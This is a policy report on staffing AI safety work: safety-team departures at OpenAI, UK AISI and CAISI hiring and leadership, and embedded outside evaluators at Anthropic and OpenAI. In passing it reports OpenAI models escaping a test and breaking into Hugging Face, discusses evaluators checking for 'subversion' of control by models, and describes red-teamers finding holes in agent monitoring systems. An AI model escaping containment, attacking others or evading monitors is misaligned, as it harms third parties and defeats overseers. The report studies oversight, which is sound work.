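The two accounts largely match on who does the work but differ on whether several subject leaders under the head of safety still make up a team. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to concentrate on AI systems that can improve themselves. That fits the spokesperson's list and suggests that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired to lead its work on all severe risks, now covers only one of them.

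The distinction matters for risks that span several subjects. A model that escapes a test and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did in July, raises questions about hacking, containment and why the model acted as it did. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now sees all of this. On OpenAI's account, Jain presumably brings the results together, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems.

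Adnkronos wrote that the change could hardly be a coincidence after OpenAI had lost its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams. It called preparedness the third safety team to disappear in two years, although preparedness is the fourth on the outlet's own list. Gizmodo was more cautious about Heidecke's departure, suggesting that an immature industry may still be working out where in the process it needs safety checks. It also noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting procedures to release products faster.

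Senior staff outside safety also left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy had all left within about a month. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year and was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. The wider turnover weakens the case that OpenAI was singling out safety staff, but it also leaves their successors with fewer experienced people to ask for advice.

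### Does the best researcher make the best lead?

A company that needs a lead quickly may promote its best researcher. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) examines what happens when firms promote their best salespeople. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for doing their current job well until they reach a job they do badly.

The data came from a company that sells sales-tracking software. The working version of the paper covered 53,035 salespeople at 214 American firms from 2005 to 2011, of whom 1,531 became managers. The economists compared how much the same salespeople sold under different managers, to separate each manager's contribution from the quality of the team.

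Firms favoured their best sellers. Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague had a higher chance of promotion, by about 14 per cent of the usual rate. But among people who became managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion had subordinates who sold about 7.5 per cent less. People who had often shared sales with colleagues tended to make better managers, but firms gave this experience too little weight. The published version, which used 131 firms, reached the same overall conclusion.

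A firm will usually promote a mediocre seller only if that person shows other signs of being able to manage, but it may promote a star seller who shows none. The managers who had been mediocre sellers were therefore selected more strictly for management ability, so the result does not mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager.

In a hypothetical evaluation team of eight with no lead, seven members each produce one unit of work and the eighth, a star, produces two. If one of the seven becomes lead and stops testing, the others produce eight units. If the star becomes lead and stops testing, the others produce seven units, which a 7.5 per cent loss reduces to about 6.5. That is 19 per cent less than the team would produce under the other lead. Most of the difference comes from taking the star away from testing, so it would narrow considerably if the lead still spent half the week on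 tests.

Firms can have good reasons to promote their top performers anyway. The prospect of promotion makes people work harder, and staff might sell less if a firm rewarded only signs of management ability. Promotions based on sales figures are also easy to defend, while a judgement about who would manage well can look like favouritism. A top performer who is passed over may leave for a competitor. Benson, Li and Shue could not tell whether these benefits outweighed the harm from weaker managers.

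Promoting the best performer makes more sense in research than in sales, because a research lead needs a good researcher's skills to choose projects, spot weak experiments and decide whether a surprising result is real. AI developers also pay their technical staff very well, so they can reward a top researcher without putting her in charge of anyone.

Red teams are more like sales teams, because an employer can count the safeguards that each member has broken. The person with the highest count may be brilliant at attacking models but have little interest in teaching others. Oversight is harder to measure because nobody can count the accidents that a careful decision prevented, so an employer that promotes on visible results will tend to overlook people who are good at saying no. The finding about shared sales suggests one easy remedy: asking how a candidate's colleagues performed when they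 worked with her.

### Early promotion or later promotion?

The main argument for early promotion is that nobody has ten years' experience of testing advanced models, so employers cannot require it. The METR researchers whom TIME met in 2024 were in their twenties, yet few people had thought as much about how to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. There was no senior evaluator ahead of Barnes. The models also change so quickly that some of what a tester learned in 2022 is already out of date.

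Safety experience from other industries can still be useful. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left in 2026 after more than three years at the company. He thought OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. People in those industries have studied disasters for decades and know how to plan so that one mistake does not cause another. A nuclear engineer would need help to understand a language model, but might notice sooner than a gifted 25-year-old that a test had no backup.

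The argument for delaying promotion is stronger for posts that involve launch decisions. A lead may have to tell executives, days before a release, that a test was inconclusive and the team needs another week. Someone who has been through several launches is more likely to know which doubts matter, and may have the reputation and savings to risk losing her job. A newly promoted lead has more to lose, and executives may find it easier to dismiss her doubts as inexperience.

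Long service does not guarantee that anyone will listen. Leike was the head of alignment when he resigned in protest, and Achiam's years at OpenAI did not save his team. Barnes left partly because she thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Robinson said he should have stayed to fight for a change of culture, but had found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. However, these accounts come from people who left, and leads who win arguments inside a developer rarely write about them publicly.

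A safety lead's ability to refuse a launch probably depends less on years of service than on who can dismiss them and whether the board will hear their objection. Early promotion is less risky in a red team, where a colleague can check an attack by repeating it, than in a job that involves deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that gives the second kind of job to someone in their twenties could reduce the risk by requiring the board's consent to remove them.

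## How do governments appoint AI evaluators quickly?

Civil service recruitment rules exist to stop ministers and officials from giving public jobs to their friends. The checks take time, and a good AI evaluator may accept another offer before a department finishes them. Britain and the United States both use legal exceptions to hire technical staff faster. These exceptions don't close the pay gap with AI developers, and both countries' institutes have still lost their leaders.

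### The British exception to open competition

British government departments normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which means they advertise the post, let anyone eligible apply, and appoint the best candidate. UK AISI began by recruiting this way. In a January 2024 notice, Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, told people who wanted research posts at the institute to apply through Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment website.

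Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act also allows the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI came to use this power.

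In 2024 the institute's parent department argued that it had to build a team quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary AI skills. The Commission accepted this argument and also accepted that leading AI specialists normally start work within a week of applying. That seems too fast to be typical. OpenAI, for example, took more than a month to fill its head of preparedness post, although senior appointments usually take longer.

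The Commission and the institute then tried "class approvals". The Commission agreed in advance that the institute could appoint a small number of people without open competition, provided it kept to certain types of role and assessed each candidate in an agreed way, which included technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported on its appointments, and the Commission checked that it met the conditions. As the reports improved, the Commission raised the number of exceptions it allowed the department. It has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

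Class approvals save time because the Commission settles the conditions before a candidate appears. But the Commission does not report how many people the institute hired this way, how much time this saved, or how well the recruits have done. It does publish the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. That band is for directors, so the list presumably leaves out most of the institute's researchers.

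The Commission also describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills for a fixed period. An institute that relies on exceptions can build a team quickly, but must later replace the people it appointed or find a way to keep them.

### Interviews, vetting and nationality

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. They also have two to four interviews, one of them with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other posts also have two to four interviews, and sometimes give a presentation or complete a task at home. The institute does not require answers in the rigid format common in the civil service, in which a candidate describes a situation, a task, an action and a result.

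A technical candidate may therefore take up to six assessments, which would be hard to fit into a week. But the tests give the institute direct evidence of what candidates can do, so it can rely less on years of experience, which few of them have.

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors their visas, which gives it a much wider choice of evaluators. Its red team leader, Xander Davies, is American. Other staff must meet the usual civil service rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or permission to live in Britain indefinitely.

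Some posts also require security vetting, which narrows the choice further. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The institute can therefore hire a researcher from San Francisco but may be unable to give her work that needs clearance. If she came for only two years, she might leave just as she became eligible for the lower levels. The institute can still use such recruits on less sensitive tests that don't require vetting.

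The AI Security Institute also looks for candidates before it has a definite vacancy. In October 2026, at least four of the eight entries on its *Current openings* page were invitations to express interest, including one for a research director. This could shorten later searches if the people who respond are still available when a post opens.

### Pay, recruits and conflicts of interest

UK AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. That is about 35 per cent of the top base pay OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Anthropic pays even the trainees in its British safety fellowship the equivalent of about £120,000 a year.

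Technical staff at UK AISI get a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like. The allowance lets the institute pay specialists more than the base salary for their grade. However, the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. For someone earning £145,000 with a base salary of £75,000, the contribution would be about £21,700, compared with about £42,000 if the whole amount were base salary.

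The same report found that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Such packages may cover several years and include shares, so they are not directly comparable with a salary, but many recruits still gave up a great deal of money. In return, the institute offers early access to models, time for research without pressure to release a product, and a chance to influence government. It also promises talented people responsibility for important problems early in their careers, which a larger organisation with more senior staff might not be able to offer.

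The recruits come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and include former weapons inspectors and public health researchers. Several leaders came from AI developers. Jade Leung, the institute's first chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist until 2026, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

People who have worked for a developer may still own its shares or want to work there again. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and chairs the institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion. His shares would have grown by less than the company's value if it issued new ones, but he still gave up a large gain. He told the newspaper that he had a mortgage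 and that the decision was "expensive".

Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not those created by friendships with former colleagues or the hope of a future job. The hope of a job matters more at an institute whose staff expect to leave after a few years, because an evaluator who plans to join a developer soon has a reason not to annoy it. The institute could reduce this problem by having colleagues with no such plans check the results.

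### Who leads UK AISI?

In its June 2026 advertisement for a director, UK AISI said that the director and the chief research officer would be equal co-leaders, jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation. The chief research officer would lead on science and technical work, and the director on policy, national security and operations. The institute therefore doesn't have to find one person who is expert in both AI research and government.

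The AI Security Institute said it would fill the director's post by fair and open competition. Candidates sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then had an informal public-style interview, a take-home task and an exercise with staff. The panel was to use these steps, which were not pass or fail, to guide its questions at a final interview. The salary range was £100,000 to £162,500, so a new director at the bottom of the range would earn less than some of the institute's researchers.

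Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had been the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the institute's creation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* page. He had also founded a technology company and advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that he returned to government in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. He knew the institute and Whitehall well, but his background was not in technical research.

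Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He already worked at the institute, although UKTN presented both men as joining it. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes how he joined the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and a graduate training scheme. He worked on the response to Covid-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees. In 2023 he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute. He was later deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical and evaluation teams.

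It is less clear who holds the chief research officer's post. The institute's introduction to de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published on 30 November, calls both men directors. Neither announcement gives anyone the title of chief research officer. Burnikell has run the research unit, so he may be doing much of that job under another title, or the institute may have left the post empty or changed its plan. On the public record, de Zoete is director and Burnikell is the other senior leader.

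Most of the people who ran the AI Security Institute in June have changed jobs. The institute's *About* page that month listed an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, has returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ after less than a year. Jade Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's careers page now lists Irving as its former chief scientist, and the October vacancy list suggests that it may need a research director too.

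After some of these moves, the institute can still draw on the person's experience. Leung still advises it, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott, the founding director whom Beaumont replaced, moved up to a senior AI post in the parent department. But the new directors cannot consult an adviser as easily as a colleague in the same office.

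They also took over during a reorganisation. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. But the move might help recruitment by bringing the institute closer to the prime minister. No attrition figures are available to show which effect was larger.

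### Direct hiring in the United States

US federal agencies normally rate and rank job applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip both for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The selecting official can then choose any applicant who meets the minimum requirements, although displaced federal employees may still have priority.

CAISI, for example, advertised for technical staff to join its Frontier Assessment team, where they would test American and foreign models, study trends in AI and brief other officials. Applicants could submit a CV of up to two pages, and officials would ignore anything beyond that. The lower of the two grades required a year of specialised experience, such as AI research or building software, while the higher required a year of more advanced work that included leading technical teams.

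Education could not replace this experience, so a doctorate alone did not qualify anyone. Unpaid work counted, and a recent graduate could presumably use research from a doctorate or fellowship if it matched the description. Applicants for every position the notice covers also had to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving in work related to information technology. Meeting these general requirements is weak evidence that someone can test an AI model.

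New staff must pass a drug test and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. They may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The agency can extend an appointment for up to four years without another competition.

The British exception limits whom the institute may hire and how, and an outside regulator checks that it complies. The American exception gives the selecting official more freedom when hiring but leaves the employee less secure during the first year. A specialist who chose CAISI over a developer would have to accept lower pay and the chance that officials would not certify her job.

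### Tours of duty

According to FedScoop, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios backed more money for CAISI in July 2026 and said it should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government between other jobs. Some people at UK AISI use the same phrase for their own time there.

Tours may attract people who would never make a career in government, and they bring in evaluators who have recently worked with the newest models. But they guarantee high turnover. If an institute's staff numbers stay constant, arrivals are evenly spread, and everyone serves exactly T years, then 1/T of the staff leave each year, and the median tenure of current staff is T/2 years.

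| Length of tour | Share of staff leaving each year | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 1 year |
| 4 years | 25% | 2 years |
| 6 years | 17% | 3 years |

Only the six-year tour keeps annual turnover within the 11 to 18 per cent that SignalFire's estimates imply for the leading developers. If evaluators take as long to reach full performance as the outside hires at the bank Bidwell studied, those on two-year tours would leave just as they reached it. An institute could combine short tours for specialists with permanent posts for the people who train them and keep the records.

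The European Commission's AI Office also began with temporary technical staff. In 2024 it advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, whom the Commission can usually employ for no more than six years. Contract agents normally have to be citizens of an EU country, so the office has a narrower choice of technical staff than UK AISI does. Unlike the other two institutes, it can offer evaluators work backed by legal powers, because the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand information from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and fine them.

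### CAISI's directors and the White House

CAISI had two directors and an acting director between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House had him removed four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted after they realised he had worked for the company.

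A former employee of a developer may have a conflict of interest when testing its models. But CAISI already requires financial disclosure, and it could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Britain let a former head of governance at OpenAI help build its institute. If the White House treats past work for Anthropic as a disqualification, it excludes people from one of the few companies where anyone could have learned the job. Other candidates may then wonder whether their own employer will fall out of favour next.

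Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over CAISI in April and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman then became acting director. He was already running CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. He still held both jobs in November.

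CAISI may also have lost technical leadership. In July, Transformer identified Paul Christiano as CAISI's head of AI safety. He joined OpenAI's safety committee in September, and he could hardly hold both positions.

The White House's request that CAISI's staff report to it informally drew mixed reactions, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will let politics influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it might change or play down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

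Defenders of the change expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, and some evidence supports them. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the government restricted them, but its findings had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. The president's senior advisers made the decision among themselves. They might at least listen to evaluators who report to the White House.

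Being part of the Commerce Department had not protected CAISI either. In June, months before the reported request, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Evaluators can work closely with a head of government and still publish. Leung advised the British prime minister while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer, and the institute released its findings on Mythos within a week.

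A better test of CAISI's independence is whether its staff can publish a result that embarrasses the White House or a favoured company and keep their jobs. CAISI was already doing badly on that test before November, and an informal reporting line makes the problem worse because outsiders cannot easily find out who asked for a change to a finding. A House bill would write the centre's responsibilities into law. Transformer argued that this would bring stability and might attract more talent, but it would help less if the White House could still remove a director after four days.

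### A reserve of experts for emergencies

Even a well-staffed institute could run short of people in a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a national AI reserve corps for the United States. The government would choose and vet experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance. The experts would keep their jobs, train together regularly, and serve for short periods in an emergency, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

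The full report, on the LawAI website, examines three existing faster routes for appointing AI evaluators and finds that even these routinely take three to six months.

| Route | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The government and the home employer can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
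| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | No way to share the cost |
| Proposed reserve corps | Vetting and training happen before the emergency | Congress or an agency would have to create it |

The strongest argument for the reserve is that it would complete security clearances in advance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to more than a year. A new hiring power would help little if the recruit then had to wait a year to read the evidence. British class approvals similarly settle the conditions for an appointment before anyone applies.

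Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Many experts own shares or options in their employer, and most would not sell them for a few weeks of government service. Restrictions on their later work could also outlast the emergency by years. The problem is worst when a developer's own model has caused the crisis. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the people who understood the models best worked at OpenAI. The government could not have relied on them to investigate their employer, and OpenAI also needed them.

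The reserve would not increase the supply of experts either. Many AI specialists in the United States are not citizens and could not get a clearance, and past drug use might exclude or discourage others. Reservists would work their usual jobs until an emergency, so they could not test each new model for CAISI. The report accepts this limit and treats emergency service separately from permanent hiring, partly because the government could not afford to employ hundreds of specialists permanently at close to industry salaries.

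The government could get part of the benefit without creating a new corps. The report also recommends listing the experts whom agencies already employ, keeping outside experts on retainer and speeding up clearances. An agency could use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act now to arrange to borrow staff from universities and eligible nonprofits, and clear them before it needs them. These staff are also less likely than a developer's employees to own shares in the developer.

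The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers the reserve the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough on its own. That may be right for a crisis that needs dozens of people from many fields within days, because separate contracts and loans would be difficult to coordinate. A small reserve, drawn first from universities and nonprofits, would be a cheaper way to test the idea than a full one. A few exercises would show how many members turn up when called and whether their employers let them go.

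## How do independent evaluators staff work inside the companies they assess?

In autumn 2026 two AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, without waiting for a government to send any. METR, which had fewer than 50 full-time staff, placed six people at Anthropic in October. A month later Apollo Research announced a team of six for OpenAI.

### Why demand rose so suddenly

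On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow AI progress and promised, as a first step, to embed independent evaluators in his own company. Sam Altman quickly promised "employee-like access" for evaluators at OpenAI too, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The White House accord of 29 September extended the demand to four more companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. But the accord is one page long and does not specify how to conduct the outside reviews it calls for, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

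California's two September laws may create steadier demand than a voluntary pledge. Both involve independent verification organisations, an idea the policy nonprofit Fathom put forward in 2025. Fathom wants governments to license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One law sets up a framework for these groups, and the other creates the state registry of auditors, which may help developers find auditors but doesn't train them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia had taken similar steps, and that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes the same idea.

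### What the evaluators can see and publish

METR's six evaluators have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to the French technology site Clubic. The company says it will generally try to share architecture details when a question really requires them.

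Anthropic gives its newer partners less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic may widen an evaluator's access once the evaluator has shown that it can keep secrets and has the skills for the work.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators. Apollo Research is looking for subversion, in which a model covertly undermines its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning.

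METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that scope. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

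| Evaluator | Developer | People and time | Who pays | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | 6 people | METR | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Not known | Anthropic | Limited at first |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not known | Not known | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 6 people for four months | Not known | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
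| METR | OpenAI | Not known | METR | Not known |
| Transluce | OpenAI | About six weeks | Not known | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Some findings; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The developers chose all these organisations. OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

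METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has since negotiated some more freedom. Unnamed sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

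METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the new terms. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

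### Can six people examine a large developer?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to miss things because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had about 20 safety staff for each METR evaluator, by Glass.ai's disputed count.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in supports Krell. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. There was so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

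Small teams have done better on narrower tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities, where one successful attack proves that a weakness exists even if the attackers have seen very little of the company. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

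It takes far more work to show that something has not happened than to show that it has. One claim Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose Apollo's six people each read 20 records of model activity a day for 85 working days, or 10,200 records in all, and find no subversion. If they picked the records at random and would always recognise subversion, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 3,400 records contained it (3 divided by the number of records read). If the models produced ten million records in that time, nearly 3,000 could still contain subversion.

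The team can do better by searching for suspicious records instead of reading at random. But its results then depend on how well its search tools work, and AI agents were a weak point of the Hugging Face inquiry.

Six people can therefore find faults and answer narrow questions, but they can't certify a whole company as safe. Krell would also rather have the six than none, and wants Anthropic to let in more as its models become more capable. The scope of the work may be a bigger problem than the size of the teams. The newsletter thezvi describes checking whether a company keeps its own safety commitments as an evaluator's primary function, and notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this.

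### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

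JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had about 110 resident examiners in 2012, according to press reports at the time. Roughly 70 came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank employed about 260,000 people, so there was about one examiner for every 2,400 employees. At that ratio, a company with six evaluators would have about 14,000 employees, more than Glass.ai found at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined.

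The difference in training is larger. New OCC examiners normally spend several years working under experienced colleagues and must pass an exam before receiving a commission. AI evaluators have no equivalent qualification. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

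Trained examiners can still miss a serious problem. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, known as the London Whale affair. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and that the OCC had failed to follow up signs that the traders were exceeding their risk limits. More examiners would have helped only if they had looked at the right records. OpenAI's evaluators could also miss serious problems, since the company can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

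Examiners can also become too close to a bank. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank retired in 2002 and took a senior job at the bank. After a Senate investigation, Congress barred senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they had examined it. Regulators also rotate lead examiners, typically after about five years. OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

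An examiner may also come under pressure from her own employer. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs. She claimed her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

Bank examiners have stronger protection than METR's staff at Anthropic. They have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Banks also pay fees to fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises them, so an industry can pay for its own examination without hiring the examiners. Anthropic says governments or pooled funds should eventually pay for evaluators.

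### Conflicts of interest

Evaluators and developers recruit from each other. METR's founder came from OpenAI. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at UK AISI before they joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that they can also weaken scrutiny when evaluators hold shares in a developer or hope for a job there, and that the same interests can compromise staff at government institutes. A small evaluator may also come to rely on regular contracts from one company.

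Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this standard imperfectly because Anthropic pays for its work. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and those businesses are more likely to buy if they trust the models.

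METR's main weakness is that it depends on developers for access. METR and Redwood wrote that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Bank examiners have less reason to worry about losing access, because a bank must admit the next examiner even if it dislikes a report.

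David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others argue that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could lead two organisations to overlook the same thing. However, people in that movement disagree sharply about Anthropic, and METR has shown that it will publicly criticise the limits Anthropic sets. Evaluators from other backgrounds would still be a useful check.

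In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. These conditions would reduce the influence developers gain by controlling access, but would not settle who should pay for the work.

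Developers worry that evaluators who work for several rivals could carry trade secrets between them. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer might discourage employees from speaking frankly, so the ban on simultaneous work seems less harmful, though it means a small evaluator needs more people.

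METR already restricts information internally. Its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, according to METR (2026). Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These rules protect the developers, but they prevent the team's six members from asking most of their colleagues to check a surprising result. Outside attackers are also a danger. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen a key to public models and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believed that no sensitive information had been exposed.

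### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

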